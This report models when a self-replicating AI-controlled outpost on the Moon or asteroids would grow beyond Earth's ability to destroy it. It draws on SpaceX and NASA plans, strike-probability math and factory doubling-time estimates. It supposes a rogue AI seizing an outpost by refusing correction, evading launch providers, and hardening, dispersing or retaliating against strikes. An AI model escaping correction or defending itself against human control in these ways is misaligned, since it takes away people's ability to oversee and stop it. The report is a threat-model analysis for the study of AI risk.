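# When an AI outpost beyond Earth would become too large to destroy

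## What an outpost beyond Earth would be, and what is being built now

An outpost beyond Earth is a set of machines on the Moon, on an asteroid or in deep space that has one controller and can make at least part of what it needs from local material. No such outpost exists yet. Its controller might be a company, a government or a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends and that no human can correct or switch off.

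If a rogue AI held an outpost of a few machines at one spot on the Moon, governments on Earth could probably destroy it with a handful of weapons. Destroying a thousand self-supplying sites spread over the Moon, the asteroids and deep space would mean finding and hitting every one, because any that survived could rebuild the rest. At some point between these two cases, Earth would lose the ability to destroy the outpost. That point would come sooner if the outpost grows fast, spreads widely, digs in or lies far away, and later if Earth can launch many weapons at short notice. Any date given for it today is an estimate.

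### Machines that build more machines

A factory on Earth usually grows because its owner buys more equipment. An outpost could grow by making its own equipment if its machines could together build another complete set of themselves. This is called self-replication, and it doesn't require any single robot to copy itself. A digger, a furnace, some machine tools and an assembly arm would qualify if together they could produce another of each, along with the power supply and computers that keep them going. The number of sets could then double repeatedly. A factory that makes only satellites does not grow this way, however many it produces.

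An outpost's closure is the share of its own mass that it can make without supplies from Earth. For comparison, a ten-tonne workshop that builds its own lathes, motors, benches and wiring but orders its computer chips, which weigh ten kilograms, makes 99.9% of its own parts by mass.

Closure by mass can mislead in both directions. If the post stops, the workshop cannot produce a second working copy, because its new lathes will have nothing to control them, and the figure of 99.9% does not show this. But a 100-kilogram crate of chips that arrived before the post stopped would equip ten more workshops. So an outpost that lacked only a few light parts would depend on Earth completely, but could keep growing after deliveries stopped until its stock of those parts ran out or wore out.

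The last term is the seed, the smallest set of machines that could regrow the whole outpost. Ten thousand solar panels are not a seed, but a much smaller collection might be one if it held every kind of machine the outpost needs and a supply of any parts it cannot make. An attacker who destroys nearly all of an outpost's mass but leaves one seed working has only delayed its growth.

### Distances

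The Moon is about 384,000 km away. Spacecraft reach it in days, and a radio signal takes a little over a second, so people on Earth can steer machines there almost directly.

Near-Earth asteroids are small bodies whose orbits around the Sun bring them close to Earth's orbit. A trip to one takes months to years, depending on the asteroid and the launch date. China's Tianwen-2 probe, for example, left in 2025 to collect samples from a near-Earth asteroid. The samples were originally due back at the end of 2027, according to *AUSBLICK 2027/Raumfahrt* (2026), a preview of the coming year in space by the German news agency dpa-AFX. That period includes the journey both ways and the work at the asteroid, so a one-way trip would be shorter.

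Mars is harder because Earth and Mars are well positioned for a launch only about once every 26 months, and the flight then takes most of a year. A mission that misses one opportunity normally has to wait for the next.

### What people are building

At the end of 2026, no factory operates on the Moon, Mars or an asteroid, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. SpaceX, the rocket company led by Elon Musk, has the plan closest to an outpost. It bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026.

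Musk first described lunar factories in the blog post that announced the purchase. He returned to them on 4 August, on SpaceX's first quarterly earnings call (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). Robots would help build the factories, which would make Starmind satellites, solar-powered data centres for running AI in space. A "mass driver", an electromagnetic track that accelerates its cargo to launch speed without a rocket, would then launch the satellites from the surface. Musk gave no details about the robots. He told investors that all this would happen "faster than you think", but Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, noted that he does not always meet his ambitious dates.

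SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for investors on 1 June before the company's stock-market listing, is more cautious. It says that the company "intends" to build the mass driver and that lunar factories "could" manufacture millions of satellites. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April that an earlier filing gave a blunter warning that the plans for orbital data centres and for settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology and may never be profitable. This caution should also be partly discounted, because US law requires such warnings and they protect a company from lawsuits.

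Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon is not a ludicrous idea, because the Moon's weak gravity means a satellite made there would need less fuel to launch than one made on Earth. That advantage does little to show that anyone can build a lunar factory soon, and Kovac added that the infrastructure would be extremely expensive.

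In its degree of closure, the plan resembles the workshop that orders its chips by mail. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX would make the satellites from lunar raw materials and ship the chips from Earth. A Russian-language report, *SpaceX включилась в борьбу за лунную базу NASA* (2026), adds that the lunar materials would make up most of each satellite's mass, and that other fairly light components would come from Earth along with the chips. On the August call, Musk named solar panels and the radiators that shed the computers' heat as parts to make on the Moon.

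But these statements are about the satellites. Whether a lunar factory could copy itself depends on how much of its own machinery the Moon could supply. Musk spoke of using robots "to scale up manufacturing on the moon", which may mean factories that build factories or more deliveries from Earth.

On 31 October Musk wrote that a lunar mass driver could launch a petawatt of AI satellites a year, according to The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute*. A petawatt is a million gigawatts. SpaceX's June filing assumed about 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, so a petawatt a year would mean launching ten billion tonnes a year, roughly five times the world's steel output. Satellites ten times lighter would still total a billion tonnes a year. Rockets that lift 100 or 200 tonnes at a time could hardly deliver the machinery for an industry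 of that size, so the Moon would have to supply most of it. If the claim is meant seriously, it presupposes something close to self-replication and is best read as describing a very distant end state. The published plans don't explain how to get there.

NASA, the US space agency, has nearer and more modest aims. It wants a permanent base near the Moon's south pole and is now buying transport, power and communications. On 7 November 2026 it named eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, that may compete to deliver cargo under a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion. It has not yet awarded the missions, according to Space.com's *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*. SpaceX is also to launch communications satellites towards the Moon in 2028 on Starship, its largest rocket. Late that year NASA hopes to launch PROMISE, a nuclear-powered rover that will drill about a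 metre into the polar ground to look for ice and other resources. An outpost can only make things from what is in the soil, so the rover's 18 months of readings would help show what closure a polar factory could reach.

Robots are to explore the base's site through 2029, and power, cargo transport and communications are to follow between 2029 and 2032. Osmonbekov put the work of making the base livable after 2032, whereas Kovac said the base, including its nuclear reactor, would be complete in 2032. Funding is also uncertain. Decker reported in *NASA’s moon base blitz* that officials expect to spend about $20 billion over seven years, and that the agency has not explained how this fits a budget that has stayed nearly flat since 2023. Astronauts may attempt one or two landings in 2028. China is preparing its own lunar research station, but weather delayed its next probe, Chang'e-7, from 2026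 to 2027, dpa-AFX reported. On these schedules, a working lunar factory before the 2030s looks very unlikely.

Data centres in orbit are much closer. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in orbit. Google announced a similar project in November 2025, and SpaceX has asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites. In June SpaceX expected to begin deploying them as early as 2028. By November it expected to start in the second half of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Secures Singulus Deal To Scale Starmind Space Data Center Satellites*, a market-news item and so a weaker source than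 SpaceX's filing.

Forethought judged in May that orbital data centres would probably not hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but might hold much or even most of the capacity added in the 2030s. The forecast assumes that SpaceX learns to reuse Starship as reliably as it reuses its older rockets, and that there is no transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. An AI that could run an industrial outpost without human help would probably be that powerful, so the forecast is least reliable in the situation this report considers.

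These satellites do not amount to an outpost because they make nothing, so an AI running on them could survive for a time but could not grow. Forethought assumed that nobody would repair them and that a data centre in orbit would lose about 9% of its computing power each year to failed chips and other faults. At that rate, without new launches, a rogue AI running on them would have about half its computing power left after seven years (0.91^7 ≈ 0.52). It would probably lose the rest soon afterwards, since Forethought assumed the satellites would work for only five years.

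### Founding an outpost or seizing one

A rogue AI could found an outpost by getting its own machines launched and set to work, or it could take over one that people had built.

A founded outpost would start small. Its first machines would probably have low closure, so for a time Earth could stop its growth by sending nothing more. The AI would also have to use or evade the few organisations that can launch heavy cargo. SpaceX says it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. The danger is that people might take the first landings for an ordinary commercial venture and learn only later that an AI controlled it.

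An outpost seized by an AI would have the size, closure and number of locations its builders had given it. If they had already put up eight complete sets of machinery, the AI would start three doublings ahead of one that began with a single set, and people on Earth would have that much less time to destroy the outpost. They would know where the machines were and what had been shipped to them, but astronauts might be nearby, which would make a government slower to fire.

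An AI that already directs an outpost's robots could seize the outpost without a break-in if it stopped accepting correction, and for a while nothing on the Moon might look different. SpaceX's plans would put the rockets, the lunar factories and the developer of an advanced AI model inside one company, so the AI running its outpost could well be the company's own.

For the next decade or two, an AI seems more likely to seize an outpost than to found one. The known plans for lunar factories are human projects, and an AI founding its own outpost would have to do alone what SpaceX has not yet done with thousands of engineers. As AI systems improve, founding one becomes relatively more likely, because a more capable system has less need of a half-built factory to start from.

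Either way, asking when an outpost would become too large to destroy makes sense only if people still control enough of Earth to strike it. They would need rockets, launch sites, weapons, a means of tracking the target and a government able to give the order. That is a strong assumption if the AI founded the outpost itself, because a system with the money and reach to do so would probably have considerable power on Earth as well. The assumption is easier to accept if the AI seized the outpost, since it might control the machines on the Moon and little else. Even then, the rockets needed for a strike could be the same ones that had been supplying the outpost.

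## Deciding what has to be destroyed and when the window counts as closed

A government that could still reach the outpost would have to decide what its strike was meant to achieve. It could try to destroy every seed so that nothing could regrow, or it could set the outpost back by some years, or strike it repeatedly to keep it small. That choice would determine how many weapons the government needed and how soon it had to act.

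People who control pests face the same choice. In their mid-1990s feasibility study, *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien distinguish eradication, which removes a whole population for good by a fixed date, from continuing control, which kills a share of the animals year after year. They argue that eradication can succeed only if hunters remove animals faster than they breed at every density, no new animals arrive, and every animal that could breed is at risk. To eradicate an outpost, attackers must likewise destroy sites faster than the machines build them, even when only a few hard-to-find sites remain. The outpost must also receive no new machines, and every seed must be within reach of a weapon.

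### What speaks for each aim

Earth could stop once it had destroyed every seed, even if the rest of the outpost survived. But it could not miss a single one, and the last targets usually take the most effort. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, hunters took 12 years to clear feral goats from less than 3,000 hectares, and Bomford and O'Brien report that finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days. They knew of many successful eradications on islands, but none of a well-established introduced pest on any continent.

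Setting the outpost back takes fewer weapons than destroying it and doesn't require finding every site. A four-year delay is valuable if governments use it to build more weapons or to stop shipments of parts that the outpost cannot make, but nearly worthless otherwise.

If the policy is to keep the outpost small, a strike can miss some of it, because the next one can deal with whatever is left. But the policy has no end date, so governments would have to keep paying for strikes against an enemy that, if the policy worked, was doing little visible harm. It may also be harder than it sounds. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment*, a paper on invasive plants, argues that some seeds will always escape a contained area, so containment generally requires the ability to eradicate the new patches they start. Many infestations are therefore no easier to contain than to eradicate.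 An outpost that could launch machines to other bodies would pose the same difficulty.

The window here is the period in which a government could expect to destroy every seed in one campaign, because Earth would have to keep attacking if any seed survived. A government could still damage the outpost after the window closed.

### The latest decision date

The model that follows is this reference's own, and a simple one. Suppose the outpost has N0 sites on the day a rogue AI founds or seizes it, and the number of sites doubles in every period T. After a time t the number of sites is

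N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

Earth can bring S weapons to the outpost in one campaign, and it must send w of them to each site to be nearly sure of destroying it. The strike therefore succeeds if w · N is no more than S, where N is the number of sites that must be destroyed when the weapons arrive.

They arrive a time L after the decision, and the outpost keeps building while they travel. A decision at time t therefore meets the number of sites that exist at t + L, and the last decision that still works is the one for which

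w · N0 · 2^((t+L)/T) = S

Dividing both sides by w · N0 and taking the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings, gives (t + L)/T = log2(S/(w · N0)). The latest decision date, measured from the founding or seizure, is then

t = T · log2(S/(w · N0)) − L

S/w is the number of sites that Earth can destroy in one campaign. Dividing it by N0 gives the factor by which the outpost can grow before it is too large to destroy, and the logarithm converts that factor into doublings. If Earth could destroy 64 sites and the outpost began with one, the weapons would have to arrive within six doublings.

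Because of the logarithm, extra weapons add little time. Ten times as many weapons add log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which is more than three years if the outpost doubles yearly and a little over three months if it doubles monthly. By contrast, a doubling time of two years instead of one doubles the time before the weapons must arrive. Each month cut from the response time moves the latest decision date a month later, however large the arsenal.

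The formula can also give a negative date. With six doublings available, a doubling time of one month and a response time of one year, the latest decision date falls six months before the founding. Any decision made after the AI set up its first site would then be too late.

Even a positive date overstates the time people have, because they must first notice that an AI has taken control and then agree to fire. Each month they spend doubting the evidence shortens the window as much as a month of flight does.

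The clearest historical parallel is the nuclear arms race. Lieber and Press (2016) write that by the mid-1960s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have disarmed the other with a nuclear strike, because each had an enormous arsenal on many kinds of launcher. They also argue that a later "counterforce revolution", an improvement in the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, has made such a strike more feasible. Better weapons can likewise cut w fast enough to reopen a window. If the outpost never stopped doubling, the window would close again unless weapons kept improving or someone struck first.

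Evidence from pest control supports the formula's dependence on size. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* cites a study of 53 weed invasions over 28 years, in which land managers had eradicated one-third of the infestations covering between 1 and 100 hectares. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* tested several supposed causes of success, including reaction time, and found that only the extent of the infestation was significantly related to the outcome. This is consistent with the formula, in which delay matters only because the outpost grows in the meantime. A slow response to a pest that hardly spreads may do no harm, and the paper still recommends acting while infestations are small.

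### How many weapons each site needs

The number of weapons needed per site, w, depends on how reliable each weapon is and how many sites there are. If each weapon independently destroys its site with probability k, all w weapons fail with probability (1 − k)^w. The chance of destroying the site is therefore 1 − (1 − k)^w, and the chance of destroying all N sites is [1 − (1 − k)^w]^N.

Suppose k, the probability that one weapon destroys its site, is 0.8. Four weapons aimed at the same site all miss with probability 0.2^4 = 0.0016, so they destroy it with probability 0.9984. The chance of destroying all 50 sites is then 0.9984^50, or about 0.92. With two weapons per site, the chance of destroying each site is 0.96, but the chance of destroying all 50 is only 0.96^50, or about 0.13.

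The table shows what a fixed stock of 200 such weapons could do as the outpost doubled.

| Sites | Weapons per site | Chance of destroying a given site | Chance of destroying every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0.999997 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.9984 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.8 | practically nil |

Within two doublings, the attacker's chance of success falls from near certainty to one in fifty. The decline is gradual, but fast enough that it makes sense to speak of a closing date. A government willing to accept worse odds would gain little time. If it sent three weapons to each of 66 sites, its chance of success would be about 0.59, and it would have waited less than half a doubling longer than the government that struck at 50 sites.

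The number of weapons needed per site, w, also rises slowly as the outpost spreads, because a small chance of failure at each site adds up over many sites. Against 1,000 sites, four weapons per site would have only a 0.2 probability of destroying them all, while six would raise it above 0.9. The latest decision date should therefore be based on the w needed for the number of sites at the time of the strike.

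*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) applies the same mathematics to interceptors that must shoot down every incoming warhead. It also shows how far k can fall below its planned value. Designers of missile defences apparently expected each interceptor to succeed with a probability of 0.80 to 0.85, but the Patriot interceptors used in the 1991 Gulf War apparently managed 0.09 to 0.25, and possibly less. Incoming missiles that broke up and swerved by accident confused them. If weapons sent to an outpost turned out to have a k of 0.25, an attacker would need 23 per site instead of four for a 0.9984 chance of destroying it, a difference of about 2.5 doublings. The comparison is loose because a lunar site doesn't swerve, but nobody has fired a weapon at one.

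Firing more weapons at a target does not help when a failure affects all of them. Wilkening's examples include a target that the defence never tracks and a broken command system. He calculates that for a 0.8 chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, a defence must track and identify each one with a probability of at least 0.978, however many interceptors it fires. By the same reasoning, an attacker who wanted a 0.92 chance of destroying all 50 sites would need a probability above 0.998 of having located each one correctly.

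Hardening takes effect by changing k. Leitenberg, writing on US nuclear forces, points out that an attacker able to destroy a missile on an unprotected surface launcher loses that ability once the missile's owner moves it into a hardened silo. The change would rarely be that abrupt, but each time hardening doubles w, the attacker loses exactly one doubling time.

### What happens when some sites survive

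Suppose a strike leaves a fraction f of the sites standing, and the survivors keep doubling at the old rate. They return to the earlier number when f · 2^(t/T) = 1, so the recovery time is

t = T · log2(1/f)

If 5 sites out of 100 survive, they grow to 80 after four doublings and reach 100 after about 4.3. Destroying 95% of the outpost therefore sets it back a little over four years if it doubles yearly, and about 130 days if it doubles monthly.

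If each weapon succeeds four times in five, each extra weapon per site cuts the number of surviving sites to a fifth on average and delays the outpost by another log2(5), or about 2.3, doublings. Two weapons per site therefore delay it by about 4.6 doublings. The delay keeps growing at this rate for as long as some sites are likely to survive.

A partial strike also sets the outpost back by log2(1/f) doublings, which postpones the latest decision date for a final strike by T · log2(1/f). This delay helps only if it gives Earth time to replace the weapons it used. A government that has enough weapons for only one campaign, and can replace them only slowly, would be using up its best chance.

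The machines that survive an attack may multiply faster than the outpost did before it. After each cull on Raoul Island, the remaining goats had more to eat and their birth rate doubled, so hunters had to kill twice the proportion of the herd to keep it shrinking. An outpost's surviving machines might likewise have a richer source of metal in the wreckage around them than in lunar soil.

A small remnant may also fail by itself. Below some density, animals struggle to find mates or protect one another, and the population dwindles, which biologists call an Allee effect. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026) models invasive species with such a threshold. Permanent eradication is possible in this model, though not in ordinary growth models. But if managers delay, the population can pass the threshold, and eradication becomes increasingly unlikely. For an outpost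 the threshold is the seed, so an attacker could leave alone any remnant that fell short of one.

### Striking repeatedly

Now suppose Earth strikes at regular intervals τ. Between strikes the outpost multiplies by 2^(τ/T). To stop it growing over time, each strike must leave a fraction of at most 2^(−τ/T), which means that each strike must destroy more than

1 − 2^(−τ/T)

of the sites if the outpost is to shrink. With strikes every two years and a doubling time of one year, the outpost quadruples between strikes, so each must destroy more than 75%. With a doubling time of one month it doubles 24 times between strikes and grows by a factor of about 17 million. Each strike must then destroy all but about one part in 17 million. Unless the outpost had many millions of sites, that means destroying every one, and the policy of keeping it small has turned into the attempt to eradicate it that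 the government had hoped to avoid.

Wildlife managers use the same kind of threshold. *On rate of increase (r)*, a study of Australian mammals, estimates the share of a population that people must kill or sterilise each year to stop it growing at its maximum rate. The share ranges from 65% for foxes to 97% for house mice, which by the formula above correspond to doubling times of about eight months and ten weeks. Actual fox control often exceeded the required level, but rabbits and mice may need more control than people had achieved. In *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, Hone, Duncan and Forsyth looked for a way to estimate such thresholds when nobody has measured a species' growth in the field. They found that the required share is lower for species whose females first breed later. For an outpost, the equivalent of breeding age would be the time a new site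 needs before it can build another. The study's estimates have wide margins of error even for animals that people can catch and count, and a threshold for machines that nobody has built would be much less certain.

When doubling is slow, repeated strikes can require relatively few weapons at a time. Suppose there are 50 sites that double in number every year, and Earth strikes every two years with weapons that succeed four times in five. One weapon per site destroys 80% on average, which is above the required 75%. Earth would need 50 weapons for the first strike, compared with 200 for an attempt to destroy everything at once. But the average number of sites before each strike would be only a fifth lower than before the previous one. It would fall below one only after 18 strikes, about 35 years later, and by then Earth would have used about 245 weapons.

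Shorter gaps between strikes greatly reduce the number of weapons needed. If the attacker could fire one weapon at each site, see which sites survived and fire again before they had time to build, it would need on average only about 63 weapons to destroy all 50, instead of 200. That reduction is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the outpost. Wilkening, who discusses this method for missile defence, calls it "shoot-look-shoot" and warns that it depends on reliable knowledge of which targets the first shots destroyed. It also depends on speed, because with these weapons the outpost shrinks only if the gap between strikes is shorter than about 2.3 doubling times.

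If Earth's supply of weapons grew as fast as the outpost, the window might never close, but the weapons would then have to be something close to self-replicating machines themselves. Research on why nobody has seen alien probes that copy themselves from star to star has explored a version of this idea, in which some probes turn into predators that feed on the rest. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) argues that predators would noticeably slow the growth only if they destroyed probes almost as fast as the probes reproduced, and that they could hardly overtake a population that is always moving outwards.

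Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated predator probes hunting self-replicating probes on a network of stars. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to model how predator and prey populations affect each other. The two populations typically settled into an equilibrium, and large numbers of the original probes survived. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that Forgan's predators could multiply only by consuming other probes. When they let the predators use raw materials as well, the predators drove the original probes to extinction and then grew exponentially.

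Judging by these results, interceptors that could copy themselves only by consuming the outpost would probably leave part of it standing. Interceptors that could also copy themselves from lunar soil might remove it, but Earth would then have to control a growing population of machines. The three papers use assumed growth rates and galactic distances, so they don't show how long any of this would take near Earth.

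### Unfound sites, changing growth and an enemy that reacts

The formulas use the number of sites that exist, but an attacker can hit only the ones it knows about. If it had a 99% chance of finding each of 50 sites, its chance of finding them all would be about 61%, and no number of weapons would raise its chance of success above that. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* notes that for decades both countries have kept the ability to retaliate because they hide enough of their weapons on submarines, armoured trucks and aircraft.

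It would also be hard to know whether a strike had worked. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* explains that finding no survivors after a poisoning operation does not prove that none exist. Searching the whole area is costly, so managers usually wait until any survivors have bred enough to become obvious, and repeat the operation. Waiting is sensible with pests that spread slowly, but with an outpost it would be safe only if the regrown sites became visible while Earth could still destroy them all. One hidden site needs fewer than six doublings to become 50.

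The model also assumes a constant doubling time. More generally, the outpost can double log2(S/(w · N0)) times before the weapons must arrive, however long each doubling takes. If the machines improve so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, six doublings take about 3.7 times as long as the first, instead of six times. If that improvement never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into five times the length of the first, and no arsenal could push the closing date any later. Physical limits would end such a trend long before then, but even a short run of it would mean that an estimate based on early growth puts the closing date too late.

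Growth could also slow. If an outpost ran out of imported chips at 30 sites, and Earth could destroy 30, the window would stay open until the outpost could make its own chips or found another supplier. Bomford and O'Brien's condition that no animals arrive from outside applies here because a single successful delivery of chips could restart the doubling.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the enemy does nothing in response. The goats on Raoul Island learned to avoid hunters and dogs over 12 years of culling, and an AI could learn much more from a first strike. It might harden the remaining sites, which raises w, or spread its machines over more of them, which raises N without adding productive mass. Estimates of k from the first strike would then be too high for the second. This is a reason to prefer one large strike, if Earth can manage it, over any plan that relies on many.

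An AI might also strike back, which the formulas leave out. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) models a missile war between two nuclear states in which each side's weapons affect whether war breaks out. In the model, an arms race could lead to war or to peace, depending on how many weapons each side had at the start and at the end. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (Mayer, 1986) replies that these results rest on questionable assumptions about when a state would attack and when it would be deterred. The latest decision date needs no such assumptions because it measures only what Earth could destroy. A government that feared retaliation might therefore not attack even while the window was still open.

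## Estimating how fast the outpost would grow

For a given arsenal, the time before the weapons must arrive is proportional to the doubling time, T. Nobody has built a self-replicating factory on the Moon or on Earth, so every published figure for T comes from a calculation. Engineers have worked out how quickly particular lunar machines might copy themselves, and researchers who study AI and the economy have asked how quickly automated factories on Earth could make more factories.

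A factory that weighs ten tonnes and makes ten tonnes of machinery a year can copy itself in a year, if it makes the right machines. If it puts each new machine to work at once instead of waiting for the full set, it doubles in about 0.7 years, because the new machines help build the rest. Either way, T depends on how much machinery a factory makes a year for each tonne it weighs, and the estimates differ mainly in that ratio.

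### Designs for lunar factories

The 1980 NASA summer study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath) concluded that self-reproducing machines were possible in theory. Its example was a seed of about 100 tonnes, according to *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). The seed included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of assembly and repair robots. The 1980 study also found that nearly full closure is vastly easier to reach than full closure.

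Metzger and his colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed starting with something smaller that cannot copy itself. People on Earth would steer the first machines, which would make a cruder second set from lunar soil. Each later set would be better than the one before, until the industry needed nothing from Earth. The team modelled this in a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time.

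The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes diggers, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, or 4 kg for all eight. Because the first lunar metals would be weak, the second set has to be 2.5 times as heavy, or about 19 tonnes. The machines run on sunlight, which is available about 70% of the time on a few high points near the poles and about 40% elsewhere. At 70%, the printers make 4 kg × 0.7 × 8,766 hours, or about 24,500 kg a year, so they need roughly nine months to make the second set.

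Half a kilogram an hour was optimistic, since commercial printers at the time of the study managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. Here is how long it would take to print the same 19 tonnes at different speeds and in different places.

| Output of each printer | Sunlight 70% of the time | Sunlight 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg an hour | 9 months | 16 months |
| 0.1 kg an hour | 4 years | 7 years |

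Adding printers speeds growth only up to a point, because the outpost must also copy the printers. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time needs about six months to produce its own mass. (Metzger and colleagues report three months, but their inputs give six.) Parts made from lunar metals would weigh 2.5 times as much for the same job, which raises the time to 15 months, however many printers the outpost has. The team therefore suggested casting most parts in printed moulds, which they thought would easily reach 1 kg an hour.

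In the fastest version of the model, people land 41 tonnes in all and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes over six steps of two years each. That is ten to twelve doublings in about 12 years, or roughly one a year. In a slower version, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years become 156 tonnes. The mass stays near 100 tonnes for years and grows quickly only once the industry can make everything itself. The team expects output to triple every year after that, or double every 7.6 months.

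*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives up to 100,000 tonnes for almost the same landed mass. The difference between 40,000 and 100,000 tonnes is only 1.3 doublings, so it hardly changes T. The team's assumptions about printers and autonomous robots affect T far more. The team called its assessment "very rough", and it relies on robots that did not exist at the time.

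Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, assumes a faster rate. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), Ellery supposes that each machine makes two copies of itself per generation, so the number of machines triples. With a generation of six months, one machine on the Moon becomes about a million in six years. Tripling every six months means doubling every 3.8 months. But Ellery did not derive the six months from a design, so this result is weak evidence about T.

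*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives better evidence on one part of the problem, how long industrial machines on Earth take to produce their own mass. A machine that rolls steel plate needs two days, and machines that make nuts need 10 to 26 days. Shubov estimates that a typical part passes through about five machines and assemblers, for a total of 12 to 20 days. Shaping metal could therefore allow a very short T. These figures leave out digging, smelting and the power supply, and they are for heavy machines with a steady supply of refined steel.

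In September 2026, according to the French technology site Clubic, David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, imagined a space industry that starts small in 2030 and doubles its output every year. Humanity would then control all the energy available on Earth by 2064 and the Sun's entire output by 2098. Output would double 68 times between 2030 and 2098, so the industry would have to start at about a megawatt. If output doubled every two years instead, the dates would be 2096 and 2165. Elon Musk thought Holz's scenario was much too cautious and expected production on the Moon and Mars to grow far faster until it reached natural limits.

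Clubic reports no calculation behind either rate, and Holz's was a supposition. Both men have a commercial interest in AI, and Musk's pay award also depends on SpaceX reaching a value of $7.5 trillion and settling at least a million people on Mars.

### Calculations for industry on Earth

The figure of about one year for Earth comes from two pieces of work that assume AI can do all human labour. The researchers exchanged ideas and used closely related methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. The first is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who describe it as rough. They start with US manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The figures are printed in billions, evidently a slip.) If all that value took the form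 of new factories and machines, manufacturers would add as much capital as they already had in 5.4/2.6, or about two, years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten this to a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and AI managers might raise output two to four times.

Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. It costs about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, which take time to build and cost more when built in a hurry. That raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI design work brings it back to about one. The authors trust this method less. Their answer is also less settled than the headline suggests,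 since the main text puts the first doublings at about a year and the appendix ends with "a few years".

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, was one of two people who suggested the first of these methods to Davidson and Hadshar. He used much more detailed data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He combined the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on how much machinery each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to compute the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

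With only one industry, the calculation fits on a line. Suppose each dollar of output uses up a dollars of materials and requires k dollars of machinery, and a fraction d of the machinery wears out every year. What remains after materials and repairs goes into new machinery, so the growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/k − d

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. If a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and d is 0.08, then g is about 0.75 a year and the industry doubles in eleven months. These three numbers are only an illustration. Binder solved the same problem for 398 industries at once, including the robots and computers that replace workers.

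If labour cost nothing and factories kept today's hours, his economy would double in 1.1 years. He then included the cost of robots and computers, doubled the costs of mining and fuel, allowed for construction delays and assumed the factories ran around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. The doubling time became 1.2 years, or nine months if the machines never stopped. With robots and computing ten times as expensive and factories keeping today's hours, it was about two years.

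In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder let the automated economy change its production methods. It could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used many workers and little equipment. For example, a steel mill in 1947 needed less machinery per tonne of steel than one in 2017. His central estimate fell to between four and eight months, and he thinks growth cannot be much faster with known methods.

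An engineer commenting on that part had estimated five weeks by imagining a miniature machine shop. Many industrial processes run about five times faster when everything is five times smaller. The engineer conceded that some, including ovens and electric motors, do not.

Binder calculates how fast such an economy could grow if someone built it. The person who shared Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This objection is weaker for an outpost than for a national economy. Voters and consumers could slow growth on Earth, but a rogue AI that wanted its outpost to grow could reinvest everything, in which case Binder's slower figures, which leave room for human consumption, would not apply.

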